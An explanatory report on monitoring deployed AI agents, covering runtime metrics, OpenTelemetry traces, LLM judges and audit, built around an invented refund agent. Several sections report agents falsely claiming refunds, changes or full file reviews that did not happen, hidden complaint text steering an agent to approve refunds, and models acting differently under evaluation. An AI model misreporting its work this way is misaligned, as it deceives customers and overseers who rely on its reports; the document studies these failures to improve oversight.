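# Monitoring Deployed AI Agents: What Runtime Metrics Show and What Independent Audit Adds

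## What does it mean to monitor a deployed AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as databases, web browsers or payment systems. Companies use agents to answer support requests, update sales records, write software and move money. Monitoring a deployed agent means measuring what it does while it works with real customers and accounts. The results usually appear on a dashboard that shows speed, cost, errors and, increasingly, the quality of the work. Auditors and other outside evaluators examine the same agents using different evidence. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US standards institute NIST, describes the field's best practices, tested methods and even its vocabulary as nascent.

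Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds (the shop and all its figures are invented). When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, applies the shop's policy and issues or declines the refund. The policy allows refunds of up to $100 within 30 days of delivery, and anything larger goes to a member of staff. A model developer trained the language model, and a vendor built and sells the agent, which uses that model. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent to serve its own customers. A run is everything the agent does on one request, from the customer's message to the last action.

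### How an agent differs from a chatbot and from ordinary software

An AI agent can do harm itself, whereas a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on what it wrote. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast in its survey of 30 widely used products. To be included, a product must work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, change its surroundings as well as converse, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. The refund agent would fail the last test because it does only one job. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. This looser definition is more useful for monitoring because every tool call is an event that somebody can record.

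The shop could also have bought an ordinary program that pays if the order is under $100 and less than 30 days old. It gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can analyse it in advance and replay its failures. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes three ways an agent differs. It can behave differently when given the same input. It chooses its own steps, so nobody knows beforehand how long a run will be or what it will cost. Its actions also affect outside systems, often irreversibly.

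Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how much an agent's results vary when it repeats a task. They ran 15 models five times on each task, with deliberate randomness turned off where possible. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts, and they average it over all tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low to modest throughout, so an agent that could solve a task often failed at it on another attempt. In the part of the test that simulated a customer-service desk, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation. One good demonstration of the refund agent is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle the next hundred customers, and if no employee checks payments before they go out, each mistake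 costs someone money.

These lapses can be hard to notice. When an ordinary program breaks, it tends to leave a sign, such as an error message or a timeout. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while the quality of their results falls. It adds that checking only an agent's final answer can miss pointless loops, half-finished tasks and correct answers reached through an unsafe action.

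*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a simulated airline service run in which the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209, yet the benchmark gave the run full marks. It was one of 63 full-mark runs by the model Mistral-Large-3 that an LLM judge, a language model that grades an agent's runs, flagged for breaking procedure. Review confirmed 60 of the 63 flags. Because the set contains only flagged runs, it can't be used to estimate the model's failure rate.

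*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger test on newer models. It ran 19 models three times each on 41 office tasks in a simulated company, where a gateway blocked and recorded every change that a model attempted. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation. False claims were the largest class, with 290 runs. Typically, a model told the customer or a colleague that a change had gone through after the gateway had refused it. Every task contained a deliberate trap, apart from a few control tasks that checked for needless refusals, so the 40% rate does not estimate how often violations occur in everyday use. The differences between models would be more useful to a shop. On the six refund and order tasks, GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs while Claude Opus 5.5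 had 12, although both had an overall violation rate of 22%. A low violation rate also does not mean that a model does the job well. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the lowest rates but completed only 30 of its 122 answered runs correctly.

A dashboard needs two kinds of metrics. Health metrics cover latency (how long a response takes), errors and cost, which show whether the service is working. Quality metrics measure whether the agent did the task correctly and within its rules. If an agent makes a wrong charge quickly and without triggering a technical error, every health metric still looks normal.

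### Testing, monitoring, evaluation and audit

Before release, the vendor and a careful deployer test the agent by sending it scripted requests in a controlled copy of the shop's systems and comparing its decisions with the correct ones. Rao and colleagues consider such tests valuable but limited, because controlled settings leave out the variety of real use, the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs, and some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may behave differently otherwise. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that commercial competition rewards fast release and discourages thorough evaluation.

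Monitoring starts when the system is at least partly in operation. Rao and colleagues count any measurement from then on, whether continuous or occasional. The shop, the vendor and the model developer may each do some of it. Their main evidence is telemetry, the data that a running system emits about itself, including a step-by-step record of each run. Complaints, disputed card payments and corrections by staff also provide evidence, but more slowly.

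A third-party evaluation is any test or review of the agent by an outside body, before or after release, whatever its method or access. University researchers might pose as customers with awkward requests, or a testing firm might get an account and a copy of the logs. *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses a stricter scale that classes evaluators as first-party (in-house), second-party (contracted) or third-party (independent). A firm paid by the vendor is a second party on that scale, so testing that a vendor advertises as "external" may not be independent.

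An audit is a more formal process in which an outside party examines evidence against stated criteria and issues a conclusion. An auditor might test the shop's claim that no refund above $100 goes out without staff approval by comparing payment records with approvals over a fixed period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits for the companies that build the most capable models. These auditors would have deep access to non-public information, which they would use to evaluate systems and practices against relevant standards and to verify the company's own claims. Other kinds of audit are less demanding. The auditor of a deployed system must also decide what counts as reasonable use. If a customer tricks the agent into giving a refund, one auditor may record a failure of the agent while another rules the case out of scope.

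The line between monitoring and audit is less settled than these definitions suggest. A participant in NIST's workshops asked what the difference was, and Rao and colleagues list it among their open questions. Purpose offers a workable distinction, since an operator monitors its own service to run it, while an auditor examines the operator's records, including those from monitoring, so that someone else can rely on them.

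### NIST's six categories

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation sorted the things worth monitoring into six categories. Its staff began with 23 papers and a draft list, and compared the draft with lists from three language models. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 invited outside experts and one with 157 attendees. (These figures add up to 216, but the report elsewhere gives a total of over 250.) The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and the literature by theme.

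| Category | What it measures | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of refund decisions that match the shop's policy, before and after a model update |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | How long customers wait, and how often the order database fails to respond |
| Human factors | Whether people get good, transparent results from the system | Whether customers understand why the agent refused them, and how often they ask for a person |
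| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Complaints with hidden text that instructs the agent to approve a refund |
| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws, standards and guidelines | Whether refunds go out within the legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Effects that spread widely downstream | Whether, across all the shops that use the agent, some groups of customers get refusals more often |

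Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. A hidden instruction that gets an agent to issue a refund is both a security event and a functional failure, and a company that counts it in only one category will undercount the other. The list is best read as a record of what specialists were thinking about in mid-2025, and it doesn't establish what companies measure. Operational and compliance monitoring made up a smaller share of both the workshop remarks and the papers than the other categories did. Human factors came up more in the workshops, and security came up more in the papers.

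There is little evidence on whether monitoring catches the failures it is meant to detect. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and 9 report evaluations in live production. No source covers an entire production system, from the incoming data to the effect on the business.

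### Who can see what

Monitoring an agent is difficult partly because no single party holds the whole record of a run. Suppose the customer with the broken lamp asks for $40 back. The agent calls the shop's payment tool, which returns a message that the request was accepted, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. That night the payment provider rejects the transfer.

The model developer receives the text that the agent sends to the model, and may log it, but this gives only a partial view of what the agent does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic but could analyse each one only in isolation, because it has no reliable way to link separate requests into a session. It could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed an action. It could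 follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own programming agent, because there it supplies the surrounding software as well as the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study of how to trace an agent to its owner, treats it as typical that the model company hosts and logs the model while the agent's software and tools run on the owner's infrastructure, where neither the model company nor outsiders can see them.

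If the vendor hosts the refund agent, it has a fuller view of the run: the customer's message, each tool call and each reply. In the lamp case all of these look right, but the vendor doesn't know the setting in which the agent is working. Staufer and colleagues describe this problem with HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to assemble their own agents from templates. HubSpot and the business both shape the finished agent, and neither fully controls or sees the other's contribution. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the business has no way to inspect the underlying model's behaviour.

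The shop has the orders, the payment ledger with its rejected transfer, and the complaints. How much of the agent's run it can see depends on what the vendor exposes. Staufer and colleagues used public documentation and correspondence with developers to study 30 agents, and found that 12 gave users either no usage monitoring or only a notice when they reached a usage limit. For many of the enterprise products, they could not tell whether a business can monitor individual runs. Records can be spread across separate systems even within one company, and participants in NIST's workshops named logging across distributed infrastructure as a difficulty.

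The customer sees the promise and the bank statement, so they may be the first to notice that something went wrong, but they can't find out why. Customer reports are valuable because they can reveal a problem early, but they are a skewed sample. One workshop participant warned that people ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. An outside researcher starts with even less than the customer, and needs permission to see anything beyond the vendor's public documents and what a test conversation reveals.

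Every company's records can be accurate while the failure goes unnoticed. The developer's log shows an ordinary tool call, the vendor's dashboard counts a completed run, and the shop's ledger shows a rejected transfer with no link to the promise that preceded it. To connect these records, the companies need a common identifier, such as an order number attached to the run, and an agreement to share data. The law may prevent such sharing. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work noting that activity logs can contain personal data, which a company cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy commitments to business customers also block sharing.

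Verification has the same gaps and adds a conflict of interest, because an outsider must ask for the records from the companies whose conduct is in question. No single company can provide the full set. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators may take false assurance from documents that cover only the model, when the behaviour that matters also depends on the tools and the setting. The vendor's logs have a similar limit. An auditor who received only those logs would pass the run that left the customer $40 short, because they would show a valid request, a correct decision, an accepted payment and a polite message.

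## How does an agent's work become figures on a dashboard, and which are reliable?

Dashboard figures are computed from records of individual agent runs. Engineers call the record of one run a trace and each timed step within it a span. The dashboard counts or combines values from thousands of spans, so mislabeling one kind of span can distort every chart that uses it.

Suppose another customer of the invented shop writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The table shows the trace of the agent's run, with illustrative figures. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and model companies usually charge by the token.

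| Span | What happens | Duration | Tokens in / out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | The whole run, from the request to the final message | 41.0 s | 6,100 / 300 | Success |
| `chat` | The model reads the complaint and asks for the order | 2.1 s | 1,200 / 60 | Success |
| `execute_tool` (look up order) | The database returns a $60 kettle, delivered six days ago | 0.4 s | none | Success |
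| `chat` | The model applies the policy and requests a $60 refund | 2.6 s | 1,500 / 80 | Success |
| `execute_tool` (issue refund) | The payment provider does not answer within 30 seconds | 30.0 s | none | Success |
| `chat` | The model reads that no confirmation came and tries again | 1.9 s | 1,650 / 50 | Success |
| `execute_tool` (issue refund) | The payment provider confirms a $60 refund | 1.2 s | none | Success |
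| `chat` | The model tells the customer that $60 is on its way | 2.8 s | 1,750 / 110 | Success |

The customer receives $120 because the payment provider carried out both the original request and the repeat. The provider's reply to the original came too late, and the repeat had no shared reference number to mark it as a duplicate.

The recording software counts the timed-out call as a success because the refund tool returned a value. The shop's programmers wrote the tool to return an ordinary message, "no confirmation received", when the provider doesn't respond, so that the agent can react to it. If they had let the tool stop with an error instead, the software would have recorded a failed span.

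### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The span names in the table come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for telemetry. Its conventions for generative AI set standard names for each kind of step and recorded value, so that one company's dashboard can read traces from another company's agent. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes a trace with an `invoke_agent` span at the top and, below it, a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool use. Labelled values on the spans give the model's name, the number of input and output tokens, and the reason the model stopped, such as a finished answer or a tool call. The conventions also define metrics for model call duration and token use.

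By default, the telemetry keeps only details such as model names, token counts and durations. It leaves out prompts and tool arguments because they can contain sensitive data, though somebody can switch on recording for them. In the kettle run, the order number and the amount are tool arguments, so a default trace would show two calls to the refund tool but not whether they concerned one kettle or two separate items. Recording the content would answer that, but the shop would then be storing every customer's complaint in its monitoring system and would have to decide who may read it.

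OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers model calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* are both labeled "Development". That is the earliest of the three stages listed by OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software. OpenObserve contradicts the specification by rating the core fields, including the model name and token counts, as "Stable / Release Candidate" and safe for permanent dashboards. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found the same label there, and no official release, as of 21 August 2026. A team that builds a dashboard in December 2026 should check that repository for a release and, if there is none, expect names to change.

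According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, a program that already uses an older version of the standard names keeps using it until somebody opts in to the latest experimental version. Two teams in one company can therefore record the same value under different names, and a chart that searches for only one name will leave out part of the traffic without showing an error.

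### What each health metric establishes

The next table gives a formula for each common health metric and its value for the kettle run.

| Metric | Formula | Kettle run |
|---|---|---|
| Latency, 95th percentile | The duration that 95% of runs do not exceed | 41 s (one run) |
| Error rate | Spans that end in an error ÷ all spans | 0 of 8 |
| Tool failure rate | Failed tool calls ÷ all tool calls | 0 of 3 |
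| Repeat rate | Tool calls that repeat an earlier call in the run ÷ all tool calls | 1 of 3 |
| Token cost | Input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price | 2.3 cents |
| Takeover rate | Runs that a person takes over ÷ all runs | 0 of 1 |

**Latency.** Engineers prefer percentiles to averages because a few extreme runs can pull an average far from what any customer experienced. If 99 runs take 5 seconds and one takes 505, the average is 10 seconds, although no customer waited 10 seconds. To find the 95th percentile of a day's 1,000 runs, engineers sort them from fastest to slowest and take the duration of the 950th. This shows that 95% of runs finished within that time, but not how much longer the other 50 took.

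Percentiles from several servers cannot be averaged to get the overall percentile. Suppose server A handles 900 runs that all take 4 seconds, and server B handles 100 runs that all take 40. Their 95th percentiles are 4 and 40 seconds, which average 22. The true figure for all 1,000 runs is 40, because the 950th run, counting from the fastest, is one of B's. If A instead handles 960 runs and B only 40, the average is still 22, but the true figure is 4. Weighting by traffic doesn't help, as it gives 7.6 seconds in the first case and about 5.4 in the second. A percentile depends on the order of all the runs together, which can't be recovered from one figure per server.

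To solve this, each server can report a histogram, which counts how many durations fell into each band. The dashboard can then add the counts across servers and work out the percentile from the total. OpenTelemetry defines its duration metric for model calls as a histogram. The precision depends on the width of the bands. If a percentile falls in a band that runs from 30 to 60 seconds, the dashboard can't locate it more exactly than that.

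A latency figure also depends on which durations go into it. OpenTelemetry's metric times each model call. In the kettle run, the model calls took 9.4 of the 41 seconds and none lasted longer than 2.8, so a chart of model latency would look healthy while the customer waited for the payment tool. GitLab, a platform on which companies store, test and release software, runs agents that write and review code. Its *Agent platform sessions* defines every duration figure over finished sessions only (a session is roughly a run), so sessions that hang or crash are left out. If a fault caused the slowest tenth of sessions to hang forever, the reported latency would fall.

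**Error rate** depends heavily on the unit being counted. If the refund tool had reported its timeout as an error, one of the eight spans would have failed, but the count of failed runs would still be zero because the run reached its end. GitLab's completion rate also counts whole sessions, as the proportion that finished. Its engineering documentation distinguishes sessions that finished cleanly, sessions that a user stopped and sessions that an error cut off. None of these labels describes the quality of the work. An agent that refuses a valid refund can finish cleanly, and a user may stop a session because they already have what they need.

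A sudden rise in errors is good evidence that something technical has broken, but an error rate of zero is much weaker evidence that all is well, because it covers only failures that a programmer anticipated and chose to label as errors. The error rate can also overstate the damage. If an agent hits a brief database outage, retries and succeeds, the first attempt is still recorded as a failed span, even though the run went well.

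**Tool failures.** Vendors define failure differently. SecureAuth, which sells access-control software, counts timeouts and faults in the outside service as errors. It excludes calls that a policy blocked, because a block is an intended outcome, and displays those separately. By this definition the kettle run has a failure rate of one in three, while it is zero in three according to the shop's own spans. Both counts are accurate, but they can't be compared, and a shop that changed vendors might see its failure rate jump with no change in the agent.

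Leaving blocked calls out of the tool failure count makes sense if the shop wants to know whether its tools work. But an agent that keeps requesting $250 refunds and hits the $100 limit every time would then show no tool failures. The shop would see those requests in the count of blocked calls instead.

**Retries and loops.** Apart from the long wait, the repeated refund call is the only sign of trouble in the kettle run. A true repeat is a call to the same tool with the same arguments, but default telemetry omits the arguments, so many dashboards can count only repeated tool names. That count includes legitimate work, such as refunding two items from one order or checking a delivery until its status changes. It also misses some real repeats, because when the payment library resends a request automatically, a single span may cover every attempt and look like one slow call.

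An agent is in a loop when it repeats steps without making progress. Teams usually detect loops with a threshold, such as five identical calls or 30 steps in a run. A high step count shows only that the run was long, so somebody has to read the trace to find out whether the agent was stuck or the task was hard.

**Tokens and cost.** At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the kettle run costs 6,100 × $0.000003 + 300 × $0.000015 = $0.0228. Most of the tokens are input because the model rereads the conversation so far at each step. The first call had 1,200 input tokens and the last had 1,750, so the shop pays for more input at each extra step. Token use is therefore a useful warning that a run has grown too long.

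Token counts are among the most reliable figures because they come from the model service and normally determine the bill. The cost in dollars is an estimate, as OpenTelemetry acknowledges when it describes the purpose of these metrics. Discounts, price changes and charges for tools can make it differ from the invoice. The estimate also leaves out the cost of mistakes, which can be larger. The duplicate refund cost the shop $60, about 2,600 times the token cost of the run that caused it.

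A low cost per run can also result from bad work. An agent that refuses every customer after a single model call would be the cheapest. Cost per correctly settled request is a better measure, but the shop can calculate it only after grading the outcomes, and health metrics do not include those grades.

The human takeover rate measures how much work the agent passes to staff. It is less useful as a measure of the agent's competence. The shop's policy sends every refund above $100 to an employee, so the rate will rise in a month when customers buy more expensive lamps, even if the agent performs as before. A low rate may mean that the agent copes well, or that customers can't work out how to reach a person and give up. Splitting the rate by cause helps, because takeovers that employees start after spotting a mistake are evidence of errors, while those the policy requires are not.

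Records of takeovers are often partial. GitLab logs an event when a session pauses for a person's input, but not in chat or interactive command-line sessions, so a rate based on that event leaves out the sessions in which a person is present throughout. In the kettle run nobody takes over, and if a bookkeeper reclaims the extra $60 three weeks later, the trace will not show that correction.

### Steps and runs that never reach the dashboard

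Every formula above depends on a complete record. A step produces a span only if it has instrumentation, which is code that emits telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* (2025) explains that some agent frameworks, such as CrewAI, include this code, while others depend on separate add-ons that may be outdated or incompatible. Two agents that do identical work can therefore leave traces with very different levels of detail. The agent with fewer instrumented steps may appear more reliable, because the error rate doesn't count failures that leave no span.

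GitLab publishes a list of such gaps in its own product. In late November 2026, its main application had three metrics for its agent platform that could feed alerts, and all three counted whether audit records had reached storage. GitLab listed session starts and finishes, stuck sessions, retries, and the number and duration of certain tool calls as still lacking metrics. It logged some of these as product analytics events, which it considers unsuitable for alerts. The agent software also checks that each tool call has approval before running it, but the interface that handles this check produced no metrics, structured logs or error reports.

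Storing every trace is expensive, so many teams keep a random sample of runs and discard the rest. If the shop keeps 5%, it has a 5% chance of retaining the trace of any particular double refund. With ten double refunds, the chance of retaining at least one of their traces is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Some teams instead wait until a run has ended, then keep every run with an error and a small share of the others. This helps with repairing faults, but the kettle run has no error, so it would have the same 5% chance of being kept as any ordinary run. The method also distorts rates. If 10 of 1,010 runs had errors, the shop would keep those 10 and about 50 of the rest, making the error rate among stored traces 17% when the true rate is 1%. To correct this, the dashboard must count each ordinary trace 20 times, since it represents 20 runs. Counters avoid the problem if the software updates them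 before it discards any traces.

### GitLab's governance dashboard

Even a page built for oversight can have narrow coverage. InfoQ's *GitLab 19.5 Makes Agentic Development a Governed Part of the DevOps Platform* (2026) describes GitLab's 15 October release as putting agent governance at the centre of the platform. GitLab's own pages show how much a reader needs to know before relying on the figures.

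The governance dashboard had appeared in the preceding version, 19.4, as a limited beta. According to GitLab's *Scope AI Governance dashboard filters to DAP for the limited beta*, it covered only the last seven days and only agents on GitLab's own Duo Agent Platform (DAP). The same change fixed two lists, one of developer activity and one of project exposure, that had always shown data for all agents regardless of the filter. Without the fix, a manager would have seen totals for GitLab's agents next to rankings that also included other agents.

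GitLab planned to add outside agents to its AI governance metrics in version 19.5. GitLab's *Add connected agents to AI governance metrics* defines these as external tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, that register an identity for the machine they run on and open sessions through GitLab's interface. A programmer's use of Claude Code is therefore not counted if it isn't registered. The main metric counts registered machines, including those whose registration has since been revoked, so it can be higher or lower than the number of outside agents at work in a company.

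What a dashboard shows also depends on the period it covers. GitHub displays its cloud agents' sessions from the last 24 hours (*Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available*, 2026), so a manager who looks on Monday morning will not see Saturday's sessions. GitHub's audit log separately marks which actions came from an agent.

GitLab's governance page also has a tab for audit events, which list what happened in each agent session. GitLab's *Audit AI events*, as it stood in late October 2026, describes this feature as a beta, with storage off until an authorised person turns it on for a group or project. A company that runs its own AI gateway, the server that generates these events, must also configure the gateway to forward them, or the dashboard will record none. An empty tab may therefore mean either that no agent ran or that nobody changed the settings. Even with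 storage on, some types of session keep only details such as timing, model and tool names, without prompts or responses.

Counting events by author can also mislead. By default, GitLab lists a service account as the author of an agent's events and records the person who started the session in a separate field. If the session uses that person's own access token, the person is listed as the author and the separate field is absent. A chart of events per author would therefore show most agent activity under service accounts and the rest under employees' names.

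GitLab version 19.6, released on 19 November, creates an audit event for every action an agent takes through GitLab's MCP server, with a label that distinguishes it from a person's own actions (Cornelißen, 2026, *GitLab 19.6*). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Teams previously had to rely on logs from each agent program, often scattered across individual computers. The new record is better evidence because the platform that receives the action creates it, but it covers only actions that pass through that server.

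### Measurements and inferences

The most reliable figures on a health dashboard are direct measurements: how long a step took, how many tokens a model call used and how many times the agent called a tool. They hold for instrumented steps in recorded runs, assuming nobody altered the records later. Percentiles from combined histograms and rates from a reasonably large random sample are almost as reliable. Token cost estimates become reliable once somebody has compared them with an invoice.

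Error rates, tool failure rates and completion rates also count real events, but a programmer or vendor decided what qualifies as an event. They are most useful for comparing a system with itself over a period when the definitions, software version and settings stayed the same. Comparing two vendors on these rates is unsafe unless both publish matching definitions.

Claims that the agent works, that customers are satisfied or that a long run was stuck in a loop are inferences. Health metrics can give somebody a reason to investigate them, but can't establish that they are true. The shop could catch the double refund with a simple query that lists every order whose total refunds exceed the price paid. The query needs the payment ledger, which is not part of the agent's telemetry.

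## Can a dashboard show whether the agent did its job well?

A dashboard can show how often an agent does its job well, but only if somebody grades the runs and knows how often the grades are wrong. The grade can come from the agent itself, a check of the company's records, the customer, a human reviewer or an LLM judge.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents about how they evaluate them. Respondents could name several methods; 74% used human review, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. The survey drew 306 responses between July and October 2025, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use, but only 31 people answered this question. The 52% is therefore 16 people, and from sampling error alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 69%. Many respondents also came from the researchers' own networks.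 In the 20 accompanying interviews, every team that used an LLM judge paired it with human review. Typically, the judge rates its confidence in each response, and experts check the low-confidence ones and a random sample of the rest.

### The agent's own claim of success

The share of runs in which the agent reports success is the easiest quality metric to collect and the least trustworthy. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, of which 1,730 failed. In airline and retail tasks, between 45% and 48% of the failures ended with the agent claiming to have completed an action, such as a refund, that the database did not contain. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. The difference suggests that checking helps, though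 Advani cautions that one set of tasks can't establish the cause.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found similar behaviour in newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. They asked agents to review sets of files and used tool-call records to check which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent's report claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

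An agent can make a false claim without inventing an action. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". The shop should still record what its agent claims, because a promised refund with no matching payment is strong evidence of a failed run.

### Checks against the resulting state

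A state check tests what changed in the database, regardless of what the agent wrote. *OpenApps* (2025), a set of simulated apps for testing agents, contrasts two versions, one of which looks for a single expected change. If the shop checked only for a $60 refund on the kettle order, the run that paid $60 twice would pass. The stricter version, which *OpenApps* uses, compares the whole state of the app with a target state and passes the run only if everything matches, so the second $60 would make the run fail.

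In production, nobody writes out the correct final state for each customer in advance. The shop can instead apply general rules to every run, such as the ledger query that catches double refunds. These rules are easy to run and their results are as reliable as the ledger, but they can't show whether the kettle was really cracked or whether the agent talked a customer out of a valid claim.

State checks also miss misconduct along the way. In an example from *EnvOpt* (2026), an agent in two runs tried to deliver audio files by a route it had no permission to use, and the tool rejected both attempts. In one run the agent admitted this, and in the other it told the user that the files had arrived. In both runs the agent later obtained permission and delivered the files, so both received full marks. According to Advani, *Beyond Task Completion* found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the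 runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes.

### Customers and human reviewers

Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, reject customer ratings as the main source of quality data because they are sparse and come from a small share of users. Relying on them can badly distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose that 80 of the shop's 1,000 customers had a failed run, and that 20% of them leave a rating, compared with 2% of the others. The shop receives 16 bad ratings and about 18 good ones, which suggests a failure rate of 47% when the true rate is 8%. Ratings can also miss failures that please the customer, since the person who received $120 for a $60 kettle may well give five stars.

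Human reviewers can read a random sample, which removes this bias, but they are slow and don't always agree. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), two groups separately judged whether agents' work met 2,458 specific requirements. They agreed on 90.4% of them, and the labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per requirement. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three people graded the same 100 runs, and each pair agreed on an average of 89% of them.

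Agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that their labels are accurate either. Luo and Gao point out that agreement can fall while the labels improve, for instance when reviewers who used to mark nearly every conversation as free of defects start finding them.

### How a judge's errors change the figure

Reviewing 1,000 runs a day by hand would take 200 hours at 12 minutes per run. This is why teams might use an LLM judge, which receives the trace and a written question, such as "Did the refund decision follow the policy?", and returns a verdict within seconds.

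Suppose the shop's judge has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0.80, so it flags 80% of the runs that really failed. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is 0.10, so it also flags 10% of the good ones. The dashboard displays the share of all runs that the judge flags:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives:

observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

The table applies this to 1,000 runs, before and after the number of failures doubles.

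| | 8% of runs fail | 16% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that the judge flags | 64 of 80 | 128 of 160 |
| Good runs that the judge flags | 92 of 920 | 84 of 840 |
| Failure rate on the dashboard | 15.6% | 21.2% |

At first the dashboard shows nearly twice the true failure rate, because false alarms outnumber the real failures that the judge catches. When failures double, the displayed rate rises by only about a third, so a manager could easily mistake a serious decline for a modest one.

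The difference TPR − FPR is the net detection rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 0.70 for this judge, so the displayed figure changes by 70% as much as the true failure rate. When failures rose by 8 points, the displayed figure rose by 5.6. If the judge's net detection rate were 0, the dashboard would display the same figure however often the agent failed.

If the shop knows both error rates, it can run the formula backwards:

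true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the first column this gives (0.156 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 0.08, the true 8%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. Its usefulness depends on how large a real judge's net detection rate is and how well that rate is known.

### What Meta found when it measured its judges

Luo and Gao describe a grading system at Meta for agents that answer customers on behalf of other businesses. The system checks whether the agent completed every valid request in a conversation and, if it didn't, classifies the reason. A failure is a model-capability gap if the agent had the information it needed, as when the refund agent misapplies the 30-day limit. It is a knowledge-coverage gap, which a better model won't fix, if the business never supplied the information, such as whether the refund policy covers sale items.

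Each judge answers one narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent invented a fact or followed the business's procedure. Fixed logical rules then use the answers to assign the conversation one of seven outcomes. All the judges use the same stored version of the business's catalogue and policies, so they can't disagree just because they had different price lists.

People check a sample of conversations. The first reviewer works without seeing the judge's verdict. If the reviewer and the judge agree, their label stands. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Senior annotators audit a sample of these decisions. Luo and Gao calculated net detection rates using the audited labels as the reference.

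| Audit | Capability gaps | Knowledge gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Initial, judges | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| First follow-up, judges | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Second follow-up, judges | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Final, judges | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Final, human comparator | 0.611 | 0.553 |

The panel of judges had been in production for over a year when Meta first measured it this way, and it was no better than chance at detecting capability gaps. By the formula above, if such gaps had doubled from 8% to 16%, the displayed rate would have fallen by about 0.2 points. At the final value of 0.550, the same doubling would raise the rate by 4.4 points.

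Nobody had noticed because each component's measurements looked acceptable, and the people working alongside the judges had compensated for their errors. A panel of good judges can still produce a poor result. If ten judges each wrongly flag 5% of good conversations, independently, and a single flag is enough to record a gap, the panel will flag about 40% of good conversations. A deployer therefore has to validate the dashboard figure as well as its components.

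Human reviewers were often wrong too. They scored higher than the judges on capability gaps but lower on knowledge gaps, where the work is mostly comparing an answer with written business data. In the two task-completion tests that Luo and Gao report, combining reviewers with the judge gave the best results. For one agent, the combined process was right in 82.1% of cases, against 75.6% for the judge alone and 67.9% for people alone. For the other agent, it was right in 81.7%, against 75.0% for each alone.

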